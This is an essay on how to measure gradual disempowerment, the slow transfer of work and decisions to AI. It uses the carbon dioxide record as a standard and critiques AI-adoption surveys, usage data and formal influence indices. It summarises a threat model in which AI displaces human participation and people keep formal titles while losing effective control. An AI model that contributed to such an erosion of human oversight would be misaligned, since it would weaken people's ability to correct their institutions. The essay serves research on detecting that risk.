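# Measuring how far work and decisions pass to AI: candidate long-run indicators

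## What a carbon dioxide record for AI would have to measure

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) contrasts this with the more familiar picture of AI risk, in which control passes to machines abruptly. A loss spread over decades is hard to see, so detecting it requires a number that means the same thing in 2026 and in 2056. Climate science has such a number in the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. For AI there are only candidates: surveys of firms and workers, payment and device records, logs of conversations with chatbots, traces in software code, official registers of automated decisions, and a few formal measures of human influence. Most of these were built for other purposes.

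### The argument for a slow loss

Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. The first is explicit control, which people exercise by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions depend on human labour and thought, which is easier to overlook because this has been true of every society so far. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a stake in a healthy and educated workforce, and it needs clerks and soldiers who are willing to turn up. A company needs staff who will stay. This dependence gives people influence over institutions even where they have no vote, and Kulveit and colleagues call the effect implicit alignment.

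If AI systems come to do people's work better or more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people, and people will have less influence over them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to secure its citizens' representation. Firms and ministries that keep people in their old roles fall behind rivals that do not, so even managers who dislike the result face pressure to replace them. The effects also spread from one domain to another. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend their growing wealth on shaping law and public opinion, which speeds the replacement. None of this requires an AI that wants power or AIs that conspire. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible.

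Some steps of this argument are stronger than others. The claim that institutions attend to the people they depend on is easy to accept. The claim that machines will become the more competitive choice in almost every social function is a forecast, and some critics hold that adoption can empower people. The most contestable step is the claim that people would fail to notice and coordinate in time. A good data series would bear directly on that step because it would make the loss harder to miss.

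Kulveit and colleagues propose economic metrics including AI's share of gross domestic product, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and the amount of money that AI systems spend without human supervision. All three are hard to measure. National accounts divide income between labour and capital, but they don't separate AI's contribution from other capital income. Corporate decisions have no natural unit to count. Payment records show who paid, but usually not whether a person reviewed the payment first. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open how to distinguish AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces them. This distinction matters because both kinds would raise most of the numbers anyone now collects.

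Others have taken up the call in small ways, but no standard series has resulted. An independent website, *Tracking AI Influence*, gathers indicators under the heading of gradual disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the worry to armed forces, where small decreases in human control might go unnoticed until people have already ceded authority. It suggests that methods like those of longitudinal studies could catch the decline earlier. By October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

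### Why the concentration of carbon dioxide works

At least one proposed AI index is modelled on the carbon dioxide record, but the comparison is only an analogy. Its main weakness is that no agreed formula links delegation to loss of influence. Delegation here means handing a task or decision to an AI system, so that the system, not the person, determines how the task is done or what is decided. In the RAND research institute's study *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for tracking the erosion of human decision-making.

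The formal proposals so far do not even measure the same kind of thing. Moon and Boudreaux work with coalitions, meaning groups whose agreement is enough to settle a choice, and look at how small the smallest such group is and who belongs to it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) takes a single person with an AI adviser and defines an index

Dis(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)],

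where V(alone) is what the person could have attained, by their original goals, with no adviser, and E[V(t)] is the expected value, by the same goals, of how things actually go from time t on. The RAND measures come out as counts of members and the index as a difference in utility, and there is no exchange rate between them. Nor does either take as its input what surveys and usage logs count, such as users, hours or tasks.

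The carbon dioxide record is a useful but demanding standard for judging the candidates. Charles Keeling began it in 1958 at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, and much of the work since has gone into keeping the meaning of the number constant. Tans and Thoning (2008) explain in *How CO2 is Measured*, a guide they have since updated, that the instrument's operators report the number of carbon dioxide molecules per million molecules of dry air. They do not report concentration in the strict sense, molecules per cubic metre, because it changes with pressure and temperature. Dry air with 413 parts per million of carbon dioxide would read 400.6 if water vapour were added until it made up 3% of the air, even though the amount of carbon dioxide had not changed. An error of that size can exceed the real difference between the northern and southern hemispheres, which is one of the things the measurements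 are meant to show.

The second advantage is that the atmosphere mixes carbon dioxide well enough for one well-chosen site to represent the globe. Keeling first sampled the air at widely spaced locations and, as the Open University's *The Keeling Curve* recounts, found virtually the same concentration everywhere once he allowed for the daily and seasonal effects of local plants. Miles of bare lava surround the observatory, but wind can still bring air from the vegetation below, so the staff flag every hour in which this may have happened or the readings fluctuate. In 2014 only 37.9% of hours had no flag. The staff keep the flagged hours in the published file so that anyone who distrusts the selection can redo it.

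The third advantage is physics. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation that would otherwise escape to space, and a short formula gives the extra heating, known as radiative forcing, to a good approximation:

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

Here C is the concentration now, C₀ is the concentration before industrialisation, ln is the natural logarithm, and ΔF comes out in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. For a rise from 280 to 420 parts per million:

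C/C₀ = 420/280 = 1.5

ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405

ΔF ≈ 5.35 × 0.405 ≈ 2.2 watts per square metre

That is a little under 1% of the roughly 240 watts per square metre that the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Because the relationship is logarithmic, each further unit of gas adds slightly less heating than the one before. The first 70 parts per million of the rise, from 280 to 350, add about 1.2 watts per square metre, and the next 70 add about 1.0.

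The constant 5.35 comes from work by Myhre and colleagues in 1998. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, adopted it in its 2001 assessment. The *Working Group I* volume of that assessment reports that the simplified expressions agree within 5% with detailed calculations of how radiation passes through the air. The US atmospheric agency NOAA used the same formula for years in its yearly greenhouse gas index but has since replaced it with a more elaborate one. For 2025, NOAA's *Annual Greenhouse Gas Index (AGGI)* (2026) gives a concentration of 425.62 parts per million and a forcing of 2.37 watts per square metre. The old formula would give about 2.28. Because NOAA had kept the underlying measurements, it could apply the new method to every year back to 1979. This avoided a series break, which is a jump caused by a new question, product or method rather than by a change in the world.

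NOAA puts the uncertainty of the forcing expressions at about 10%, against less than 1% for the measured concentrations, and states that its index does not predict future climate. How much the planet warms in response to a given forcing depends on clouds, oceans and other factors, so even the carbon dioxide record does not measure the harm directly. A delegation series could reasonably have the same limit, provided somebody could state how delegation relates to an intermediate effect, as concentration does to forcing. At present nobody can say even what shape that relationship has. Moon and Boudreaux note theories on which the capacity to take decisions back disappears once erosion passes some threshold. The last tenth of delegation would then matter far more than the first, unlike in a logarithmic relationship, where each further increase adds less.

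### Five tests

The carbon dioxide record has two further strengths. First, its readings are far below the upper limit of the scale. The concentration stayed between 270 and 280 parts per million from the end of the last ice age until about 1850 and has risen by more than half since, and it could double from here without nearing that limit. The share of firms that use AI, by contrast, cannot go above 100%. Second, outsiders check the readings. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography runs its own instruments at Mauna Loa, with separate calibration and rules for selecting background air. Tans and Thoning report that its monthly means differed from NOAA's by an average of 0.07 parts per million between 1974 and 2019.

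This gives five tests for any series that might track the handing over of work and decisions to AI.

1. Fixed meaning: the number stands for the same quantity every year, whatever instrument, product or questionnaire produces it.
2. Known link to the harm: a stated and tested relation connects a change in the number to a change in human influence.
3. Wide coverage: the number speaks for the whole economy or society, or for a part of it whose relation to the whole is known.
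4. Room to rise: the number can go on climbing for as long as the thing it tracks does.
5. Open checking: outsiders can obtain the underlying data or repeat the measurement independently.

A measurement can keep the same meaning even when the instrument changes. In April 2019 NOAA replaced the analyser at Mauna Loa with one that works on a different optical principle, and the record continued because staff calibrate the readings against cylinders of air with known carbon dioxide content. They repeat the full calibration about every two weeks. They also check the analyser by measuring gases of known content as if they were unknown samples. Surveyors of AI have no equivalent reference task or decision that they could use each year to check whether their instrument's readings had drifted.

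Wide coverage will be expensive because an AI series will need a broad sample. Keeling could measure carbon dioxide from one mountain because the gas mixes through the atmosphere. Delegation varies by occupation and place, so a figure for programmers in California cannot be used to estimate delegation in hospitals in Lagos. AI use varies even within one country's financial sector. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found AI in use at 95% of the insurers that responded and at 57% of the firms that run payment systems, exchanges and similar infrastructure.

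### From adoption to disempowerment in one loan office

Much confusion about AI statistics comes from treating a measure of one stage of the process as a measure of a later one. A loan office, for example, might have ten officers and a thousand applications a month.

In the first year, one officer lets a chatbot draft letters to applicants. This counts as adoption, a yes-or-no measure of whether a person or firm uses AI at all in a stated period. If a statistics agency asks the office whether it uses AI, the answer changes from no to yes, and it stays yes however much more the office uses AI later.

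In the second year all ten officers draft all their letters this way. Intensity, which is how much AI its users use, has risen. It can be measured in hours, money, tasks or tokens (the units of text, roughly a short word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes). The bill may be ten times what it was, but officers still decide every loan.

In the third year the software starts to read the applications and recommend an answer, and an officer clicks to confirm. Delegation becomes difficult to count at this stage. Officers who overturn one recommendation in five are still deciding, but if they overturn one in a thousand after a ten-second glance, the software is in effect deciding, even though the office's rulebook has not changed. In the fourth year the office drops the click for loans under £20,000. The delegation is now explicit, and the office could count it as a share of applications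 or of the money lent. The two shares might differ widely because most of the loans are small.

None of this yet amounts to disempowerment. The directors set the lending policy, and they can change it, read the refusals, and switch the software off. A refused applicant can complain or go to another lender, and parliament can outlaw the arrangement. Disempowerment would mean that these corrections had stopped working. Nobody in the office could assess a loan any longer, every rival lender would run on similar software, and a change of policy would no longer alter who got the money. Disempowerment would also have to reach well beyond lending, because Kulveit and colleagues are writing about economies and states. A single office cannot be disempowered in their sense, however little its staff do.

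Two other works describe the same gap more abstractly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use language models in practice, holds that deferring to an AI is not in itself a sign of disempowerment, nor necessarily a problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that dependence need not end in disempowerment either, but warns that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. The loan office's directors, for example, would still hold their titles and sign the annual report. An organisation chart is therefore poor evidence of whether people have kept or lost influence.

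*Who's in Charge?* also suggests how the stages might connect. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems that work alone. Suppose that loan officers who lean on the software process loans faster than those who don't, but their decisions drift away from what they would have chosen on reflection. Their offices still win the business because they are faster, so lending as a whole drifts, even though a person still confirms every loan. A series that counted only decisions made without human involvement would not show this drift.

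The example has a real counterpart in Upstart, a US company that runs an AI lending marketplace for banks. Upstart advertises that more than 91% of its loans go through with no human involvement on its side, and says that lenders keep complete control of their credit policy. Both are the company's claims about its own product, but they are compatible, because people can delegate nearly all individual decisions and still write the rules. The figure also shows why an indicator needs room to rise. In the periods that Stock Analysis' *Upstart Holdings, Inc. (UPST)* lists, the automated share stays between 89% and 92% while loan volume goes from $5.08 billion to $9.92 billion. The percentage therefore misses an approximate doubling in the value of lending that passes through the software without a person.

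In British finance, AI adoption is much higher than the delegation of decisions to AI. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 75% of the 118 firms that responded used AI. Of their use cases (particular applications, such as fraud detection), 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% involved fully autonomous decisions. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that adoption was 86% in the next round, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). A Chinese news report on the same survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that 80% of firms had deployed AI agents (systems that can act using tools) and that 2% gave those agents a high degree of autonomy.

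The 2% figures for 2024 and 2026 can't be compared to see whether delegation changed, because the first is the share of use cases that were "fully autonomous" and the second is the share of firms whose agents had "high autonomy". The agents in those firms could be taking a negligible or a very large share of decisions, depending on the firms. The 2024 figure also gives each use case equal weight, though firms rated 62% of theirs as being of low importance to the business. The survey comes from a central bank and a regulator, and goes to firms that have reason to answer carefully, but it fails the test of fixed meaning on delegation, the quantity that matters most here.

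### Flow and stock

Carbon dioxide emissions are a flow, measured in tonnes a year, while the concentration is a stock, the amount that has built up in the air. Heating depends on the stock. Emissions and concentration can move quite differently because the oceans and land absorb some of the gas. NOAA notes that only about half of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel has stayed in the atmosphere. In 2025 the concentration rose by 2.06 parts per million, less than the average annual rise of 2.5 over the preceding decade, but it still reached its highest level on record.

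A flow can even rise while its stock falls, so measuring only the flow can mislead. Emissions of CFC-11, an industrial gas that damages the ozone layer and traps heat, rose for a time between 2013 and 2018 despite an international ban on production. Its concentration kept falling throughout, because the air was losing the old gas faster than new emissions replaced it.

For AI, the flow is the tasks and decisions that people hand over this year. The stock is the dependence that has accumulated: skills that staff have lost or never learned, posts that no longer exist, procedures that assume an answer in seconds, and contracts that are costly to leave. The loan office shows how much the two can differ. In the first month of automatic decisions, the software might settle 900 of 1,000 applications. The flow is large, but the office still employs its ten officers, who could take the work back right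 away. Ten years later, a recession halves the number of applications, and the software settles 450 a month. The flow has fallen by half, but the office depends on the software more than before, because the last officer who could judge a loan has retired and nobody there could take the work back.

Dependence is presumably the quantity that matters for disempowerment, as concentration is for heating, since it determines whether people can reverse course. About half of emitted carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, and scientists can track how that fraction varies from year to year. But nobody has measured what fraction of delegated tasks leaves lasting dependence, or how quickly training and practice reduce it. The fraction surely varies by task, and some lost skills, such as formatting letters in an office, matter little. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism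 Forum, puts this near the top of its list of open problems, framed as the questions of which kinds of thinking people can safely delegate and when the effects on individuals add up to a loss of influence for institutions and societies.

Surveys of use, payments, tokens and conversation logs all record flows. Measuring the stock requires a test more like a fire drill. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The loan office could switch the software off for a week each year and measure how many applications its staff decided, and how well.

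## Surveys of firms and workers

Statistics offices ask firms whether they use AI, a much simpler question than whether they could manage without it. The answers measure only adoption. Still, few other records cover so much of an economy, and in the United States new results come out every two weeks.

### The Census Bureau's question

The American figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Its sample is about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels of roughly 200,000, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). Each panel gets a nine-minute questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year. Two consecutive readings therefore come from different businesses, and an average must span six surveys to include every panel once. A summary sheet from the US National Academies describes the survey as covering all employers except farms.

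About one in ten of these businesses replied to each survey in late 2025, giving about 20,000 responses per survey, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note. Only 2.2% of the responses came from firms with 250 or more staff, or about 440 large firms per survey.

That is weak support for some of the ways people use the data. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo Global Management published a chart on which AI use at the largest firms seemed to slip from around 14% to 12%. The dip did not last. When the programmer Simon Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, use in the same group had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, by then under a broader survey question.

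The original question ran from September 2023. The Bureau asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", and gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. Allen explains that the designers chose the narrow phrase to pick up significant use, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) contrasts production with simple tasks such as drafting emails. Tabarrok (2026) recounts in *AI and Employment* that the share of firms answering yes started at 3.7%. The think tank EIG puts it at 4.6% at the start of 2024 and 10% in September 2025.

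On 17 November 2025 the Bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions". The next reading was 17.3%.

### Two changes of wording

Nearly all of that jump came from the change in wording. Under the old question, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025. The last old reading and the first new one were about two months apart because a government shutdown stopped all collection from 1 October to 13 November, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. Two months of growth at the earlier pace would have added about 0.7 percentage points, and the new wording accounts for the remaining 6.6 or so.

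Real growth then took eleven months to raise the rate by the same amount again. The consultancy page Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the Bureau's downloads and shows the national rate rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Plotting the old and new answers as one line would show two surges of equal size, only the second of which was real growth.

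The answers since November 2025 form a new series, and neither Allen nor Willison tries to join it to the old one. A simple splice would multiply the old figures by about 1.7. But Allen compared five large industries and found that the change raised the measured rate by 47% in professional services (a multiplier of about 1.5) and by 159% in manufacturing (about 2.6). That makes sense, since a consultant who drafts a report with a chatbot is already producing a service, while a manufacturer is more likely to use one in its sales office. The multiplier probably also changes as firms find new uses. A firm's answer from 2024 can't be recalculated, as NOAA's stored measurements can, to show what the firm would have said about its sales office.

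The series broke again within a year. Since 19 October 2026, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", because President Trump renamed the technology by executive order. At the same time, the Bureau changed its examples from technologies to uses, such as data analysis, marketing, coding, customer service and pricing.

| Collection | Technology named | Where the firm used it | Readings |
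|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence | "in producing goods or services" | 3.7% to about 10% |
| November 2025 to mid-October 2026 | Artificial Intelligence | "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% to 24.6% |
| From 19 October 2026 | Super Intelligence | "in any of its business functions" | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

The latest figure in Kent Applied's table, 25.0%, is for the two weeks to 1 November 2026. The renaming appears to have had little effect. The rate fell by 0.4 points and then rose by 0.8, which is ordinary movement for this survey. In health care and social assistance it fell by three points at the change, but it had risen by 2.8 points in the previous two weeks. It's also possible that the strange name reduced the number of yes answers while the more concrete examples increased it by about as much.

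The renaming may instead have led more firms to choose a third answer, "do not know". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of firms now choose it. The share was 10 to 11% in late 2025, though nobody has established that the renaming caused the rise. The "do not know" group is nearly twice as large as the increase in adoption over the preceding eleven months. If every firm in it used AI, the true adoption rate would be about 39%.

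While the question's wording stays the same, though, the survey seems to give consistent results. The Bureau draws a new sample each year and leaves out businesses from the previous one for at least a year. When the sample last changed, in late July 2026, the result moved only from 21.5% to 21.8%. This comparison between different sets of firms is the closest thing in this field to NOAA's practice of checking its analyser with a known gas.

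Firms have also become good at predicting their own AI use. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, which TechInformed (2026) summarises, compared the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months with the share that later did. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were.

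### Europe's list of technologies

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, coordinates a yearly survey of firms with at least ten employees in 32 countries. A firm counts as an AI user if it uses any of eight listed technologies, including speech recognition, image recognition and the generation of written language, for any business purpose. The EU-wide share of AI users was 7.7% in 2021, 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025).

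The first 2026 results from national statistics offices show a much faster rise. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in Germany rose from 26% to 37% in a year. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a gain of 17 points. Latvia's share is only 18.5%, but Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) reports that it rose by 6.3 points, or about half, in a year.

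An adoption rate can also approach its ceiling early. In Finland's publishing and information technology sector, 96% of firms already use AI, so the rate can rise by at most four percentage points, however much those firms hand over to AI in the next thirty years.

American firms appear to lag behind these figures, which is odd because American workers report more AI use than European workers. For two years, researchers also had to explain why surveys of US workers found 35 to 40% of them using AI on the job while the Census Bureau found 5 to 7% of firms using it. Some early papers concluded that AI was spreading slowly through firms. In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), Alexander Bick and four other economists argue that most of this gap came from the questionnaires.

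Their argument relies on the European survey's data on what firms use AI for. Among European firms that use AI, only about 21% use it in production processes, compared with 35% in marketing and sales, 31% in the organisation of business processes, and 23% in accounting and controlling. On average, about five times as many European firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. Countries where a larger share of firms use AI also tend to have a larger share using it in production, so one share predicts the other reasonably well.

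In early 2025 about 7% of US firms used AI in production, against an EU average of about 4%. Applying the European ratio gives:

7% × 5 ≈ 35%

The economists estimate 34% from the full cross-country relationship. That would put the United States level with the Netherlands, among Europe's heaviest users.

The Census Bureau then changed its question, which allowed a test of the prediction. The new rate was 17%, half of what the European pattern implied. But production use had risen to 10% by then, and for that rate the same relationship predicts 45.4%, so the true shortfall was larger than half. Broadening the question multiplied the American figure by 1.7, while the European pattern suggested a factor between four and five.

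The economists consider two explanations for the shortfall. The first is that Eurostat omits the smallest firms, but removing firms with fewer than ten employees from the American data makes little difference. They put more weight on the second, which is that Eurostat's question lists specific technologies. A manager asked about "image recognition" may remember the camera on the packing line, but may think only of chatbots when asked about "Artificial Intelligence". The Bureau's occasional supplements, which ask about more technologies and functions, yield higher rates than its standard question, which fits this explanation.

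Another reason, suggested by Allen, is that businesses that answered a question about production for two years may have learned that the Bureau means serious use, and may keep answering that way after the wording has changed. Many American firms may also have always read "producing goods or services" loosely, so that the old 10% already included much marketing and office work. The small multiplier in professional services is consistent with this, but manufacturing's multiplier of 2.6 is also well below five, so loose reading is unlikely to explain everything.

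The analysis establishes that changing a few words in a survey question can change a country's measured AI adoption rate by a factor of nearly two, and that replacing a general question with a list might change it by about as much again. It does not establish that a third or more of US firms were using AI in 2025, because that figure assumes that a European ratio holds in the US, where firms answered a different question, and the one direct check contradicted that assumption. For the same reason, comparing Germany's 37% with America's 25% does not show which country's firms use more AI.

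### Counting firms or counting jobs

Much of the remaining disagreement between surveys comes from how they weight firms. Suppose an economy has ten firms, one with 910 employees that uses AI and nine with 10 employees each that don't. The adoption rate is 10% if every firm counts equally, but 91% if firms are weighted by employment.

Share of firms that use AI: 1/10 = 10%

Share of employment in firms that use AI: 910/(910 + 9 × 10) = 910/1,000 = 91%

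Both figures describe the same economy. The second, 91%, is the employment-weighted rate, in which each firm counts in proportion to its staff. This rate can be much higher than the share of workers who use AI. If only 20 employees of the big firm use it, that share is 20/1,000, or 2%.

The real economy is nearly as lopsided as the example. Allen reports that firms with at least 250 staff make up 0.9% of US firms and 56.2% of employment, while about 57% of firms have fewer than five employees. The standard Census figure counts every firm equally, so it mostly reflects very small businesses. The employment-weighted rate is probably more relevant to disempowerment, because a bank with 50,000 staff affects more people than a florist does. The employment-weighted rate also approaches its ceiling sooner.

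Between November 2025 and January 2026, the Census Bureau added a long supplement on AI to its regular survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Bureau working paper that analyses the answers, puts adoption at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate was 50 to 60%.

In the supplement, the Bureau asked about AI use in 15 business functions, and 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52% of firms using AI), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). A separate set of questions covered workers' tasks. In 23% of firms, or 41% when weighted by employment, workers used AI for tasks such as writing, analysing documents and searching for information. This is more than the share of firms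 that used AI in any business function, and according to the working paper, workers sometimes use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it.

Some answers bear on whether firms are coming to need fewer people, which is the mechanism that matters in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Two thirds of the firms using AI said they used it only to support tasks that people do. According to the National Academies' sheet, 71% of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI had replaced only a small number. The Bureau has also asked firms twice, in the same words, how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease.

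Unlike the headline rate, those two readings have a fixed meaning, and Tabarrok takes them as good news about jobs. They are somewhat reassuring, but the question covers total headcount over six months, and a firm that stops replacing people who leave, or that grows without hiring, may well report no effect. The measure also counts firms rather than jobs, so one large employer that cut thousands of posts would barely change the result.

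*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* contains one result that could support a long-run indicator. Firms that used AI in more functions, and that spent more on accompanying training, workflows and technology, were more likely to report that AI had reduced employment. Firms whose workers used AI for more tasks were not, after accounting for those other factors. The number of functions is therefore more informative about a firm's need for labour than whether its workers have chatbots. This is a correlation at one point in time, and only about 2% of firms reported any decrease, so the result could easily change. Still, the number of functions per firm is a better candidate than the adoption rate because it has more room to rise and at least a tentative link to reduced employment.

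### What workers report

Workers can describe their own habits, so researchers don't have to rely on one person to answer for the whole firm. The main American source is the Real-Time Population Survey, which Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have used since August 2024 to ask people each quarter about generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images). Allen reports that 40.7% of the workforce used it for work in November 2025, up 9.7 percentage points in a year. The survey also tracks how often people use it. In the week before the interview, 35.2% had used it at least once and 12% had used it every day.

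Other surveys give higher totals. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employed adults in the first quarter of 2026, and The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) reports that 50% used AI in their role, up from 46% the quarter before. That figure includes people who use AI only a few times a year. The Census Bureau, which surveys households as well as firms, asked people in March 2026 whether they had used AI for any of 11 work tasks, and its *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% had. Nearly a third of those who had done so had not used AI at all in the week before.

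The totals differ by 14 points, but most of the gap disappears when the survey questions are about daily use and the results use the same base.

| Survey | Date | Workers who use AI | Daily users, as a share of those | Daily users, as a share of all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | 41% | 29% | 12% |
| Gallup | First quarter of 2026 | 50% | 26% | 13% |
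| Census household survey | March 2026 | 55% | 24% | 13% |

The surveys find nearly the same number of people who rely on AI every working day, but different numbers of occasional users. People can remember whether they used AI every day last week, but a question about whether they "use AI" leaves them to decide whether one request in February counts. Percentages are also comparable only when they share a base. A fourth survey, by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, found that 33% of workers who use generative AI do so daily. Because this is a share of users, it should be compared with the 29%, not with the 12% in the Real-Time Population Survey.

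The surveys disagree on the direction of change. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (also known as the Adoption Monitor) compares the main ones. In its November 2026 update, the share of workers using AI continues to rise towards 50% in Gallup and the Real-Time Population Survey but falls in the latest round from Hartley and colleagues. All of these surveys aim to describe the same workforce, yet they don't agree closely, as the two laboratories measuring carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa do.

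The fall in the Hartley series is more likely to come from sampling or wording than from a real decline, because the other two surveys show a rise, as do payment and firm data. But a reader who had only the Hartley series would have concluded that the decline was real, and most countries have at best one such series. Several imperfect surveys of the same people, repeated for years, are therefore more useful than a single good survey. Surveys that AI companies such as Anthropic run among their own customers can't fill the gap, because they leave out everyone who has stopped using AI or never started.

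Time is a better unit than users for an indicator that has to last for decades, because hours can keep growing after everyone uses AI. The Census household survey asked people who had used AI in the last week how many extra hours their work would have taken without it. A quarter answered less than one hour, 31% one or two, and 15% more than four. One in ten thought AI had saved no time, and 3% thought it had made their work take longer. Respondents had to guess how a week without AI would have gone, and people are probably poor at such guesses. The answers also measure time saved, which can fall as dependence grows. Someone who has forgotten how to do a task without AI can no longer estimate how long it used to take.

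### What executives report

The highest figures that appear official come from surveys of senior executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The central banks and university behind the survey asked identical questions in each country between November 2025 and January 2026. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* puts the rate at 78% in the United States and 59% in Australia.

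At the time, the Census Bureau put the figure for the United States at 18%. Allen attributes much of the difference to weighting, since the executives' 78% is weighted by employment and their survey contains far more large firms. In the Census supplement, weighting by employment raises the Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap, so most of the gap has some other cause.

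Several causes are plausible. The executive survey covers separate applications, such as text generation, data processing with machine learning, and robotics, so it has the same advantage as Eurostat's list. The finance chief of a large company may also know of projects that the employee who fills in the Census form doesn't know about. Executives also have reasons to exaggerate. Allen notes that senior leaders may now feel pressure to present AI as an efficiency measure, whereas two or three years ago firms worried about security and might have preferred not to disclose their use. If so, part of the measured rise in adoption since 2023 comes from firms becoming more willing to report AI use. None of these surveys can separate that from a change in actual use, which is a serious weakness in a series meant to last thirty years.

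Payment records fall between the two. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses data from the card company Ramp, reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026.

More than two thirds of the executives surveyed regularly used AI themselves, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. These forecasts can be checked by 2029.

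A later round, presented by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, ran from May to July 2026 and included Canada, Mexico and South Africa. Executives in most countries expected their firms to use more of every kind of AI over the next three years except generative AI, which they expected their firms to use less. They may be disappointed with generative AI, or they may expect it to become part of ordinary office software and no longer think of it as something the firm "uses".

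### What respondents don't know

That second possibility points to the main long-run problem with asking people about AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns that self-reports capture what people are likely to consider generative AI and may miss embedded uses, such as spell checking and autocomplete. Missing a spell checker hardly matters, but the loan office might buy its scoring software from an outside supplier as a "credit decision platform". Its manager could then honestly tell the Census Bureau that the business does not use AI, even though software decided nine in ten applications.

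Errors of this kind probably grow with time, because people stop thinking of a technology by name once it becomes a routine part of work. Few people who take a lift today would report using an automated vehicle, although lifts once had operators. By 2056, a survey question about AI might show falling adoption even as people hand over more work and decisions to it than ever. The carbon dioxide record does not have this problem, because measuring the gas does not depend on whether people notice it.

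Employers also miss some of their own staff's AI use. Early workplace surveys found employees using AI without their managers' knowledge or approval, though Allen doubts that this still explains much of the difference between surveys, given how many executives now report adoption. The Census Bureau's two surveys suggest that it still matters. According to the firms, 41% of private employees worked in businesses where any worker used AI for tasks. According to the households, 55% of workers had used AI for tasks themselves. The first figure should be the larger, because it counts everyone at those firms, whether or not they use AI. Part of the discrepancy arises because the business survey leaves out government staff and the self-employed, and because the surveys were a couple of months apart. These differences probably can't explain all of it unless nearly everyone in the firms that reported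 AI use uses it.

Hardly any of these surveys cover who makes decisions, so even a perfectly informed respondent's answers would be of little use for tracking disempowerment. The closest item in the European survey covers the use of AI to automate workflows or assist in decision-making. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) found that 6.2% of enterprises used AI in this way in 2025, while 20.2% used it at all. But the item doesn't separate automation from assistance, which is the distinction that matters here. A firm whose software rejects applicants would give the same answer as one whose software highlights a paragraph for a human reader.

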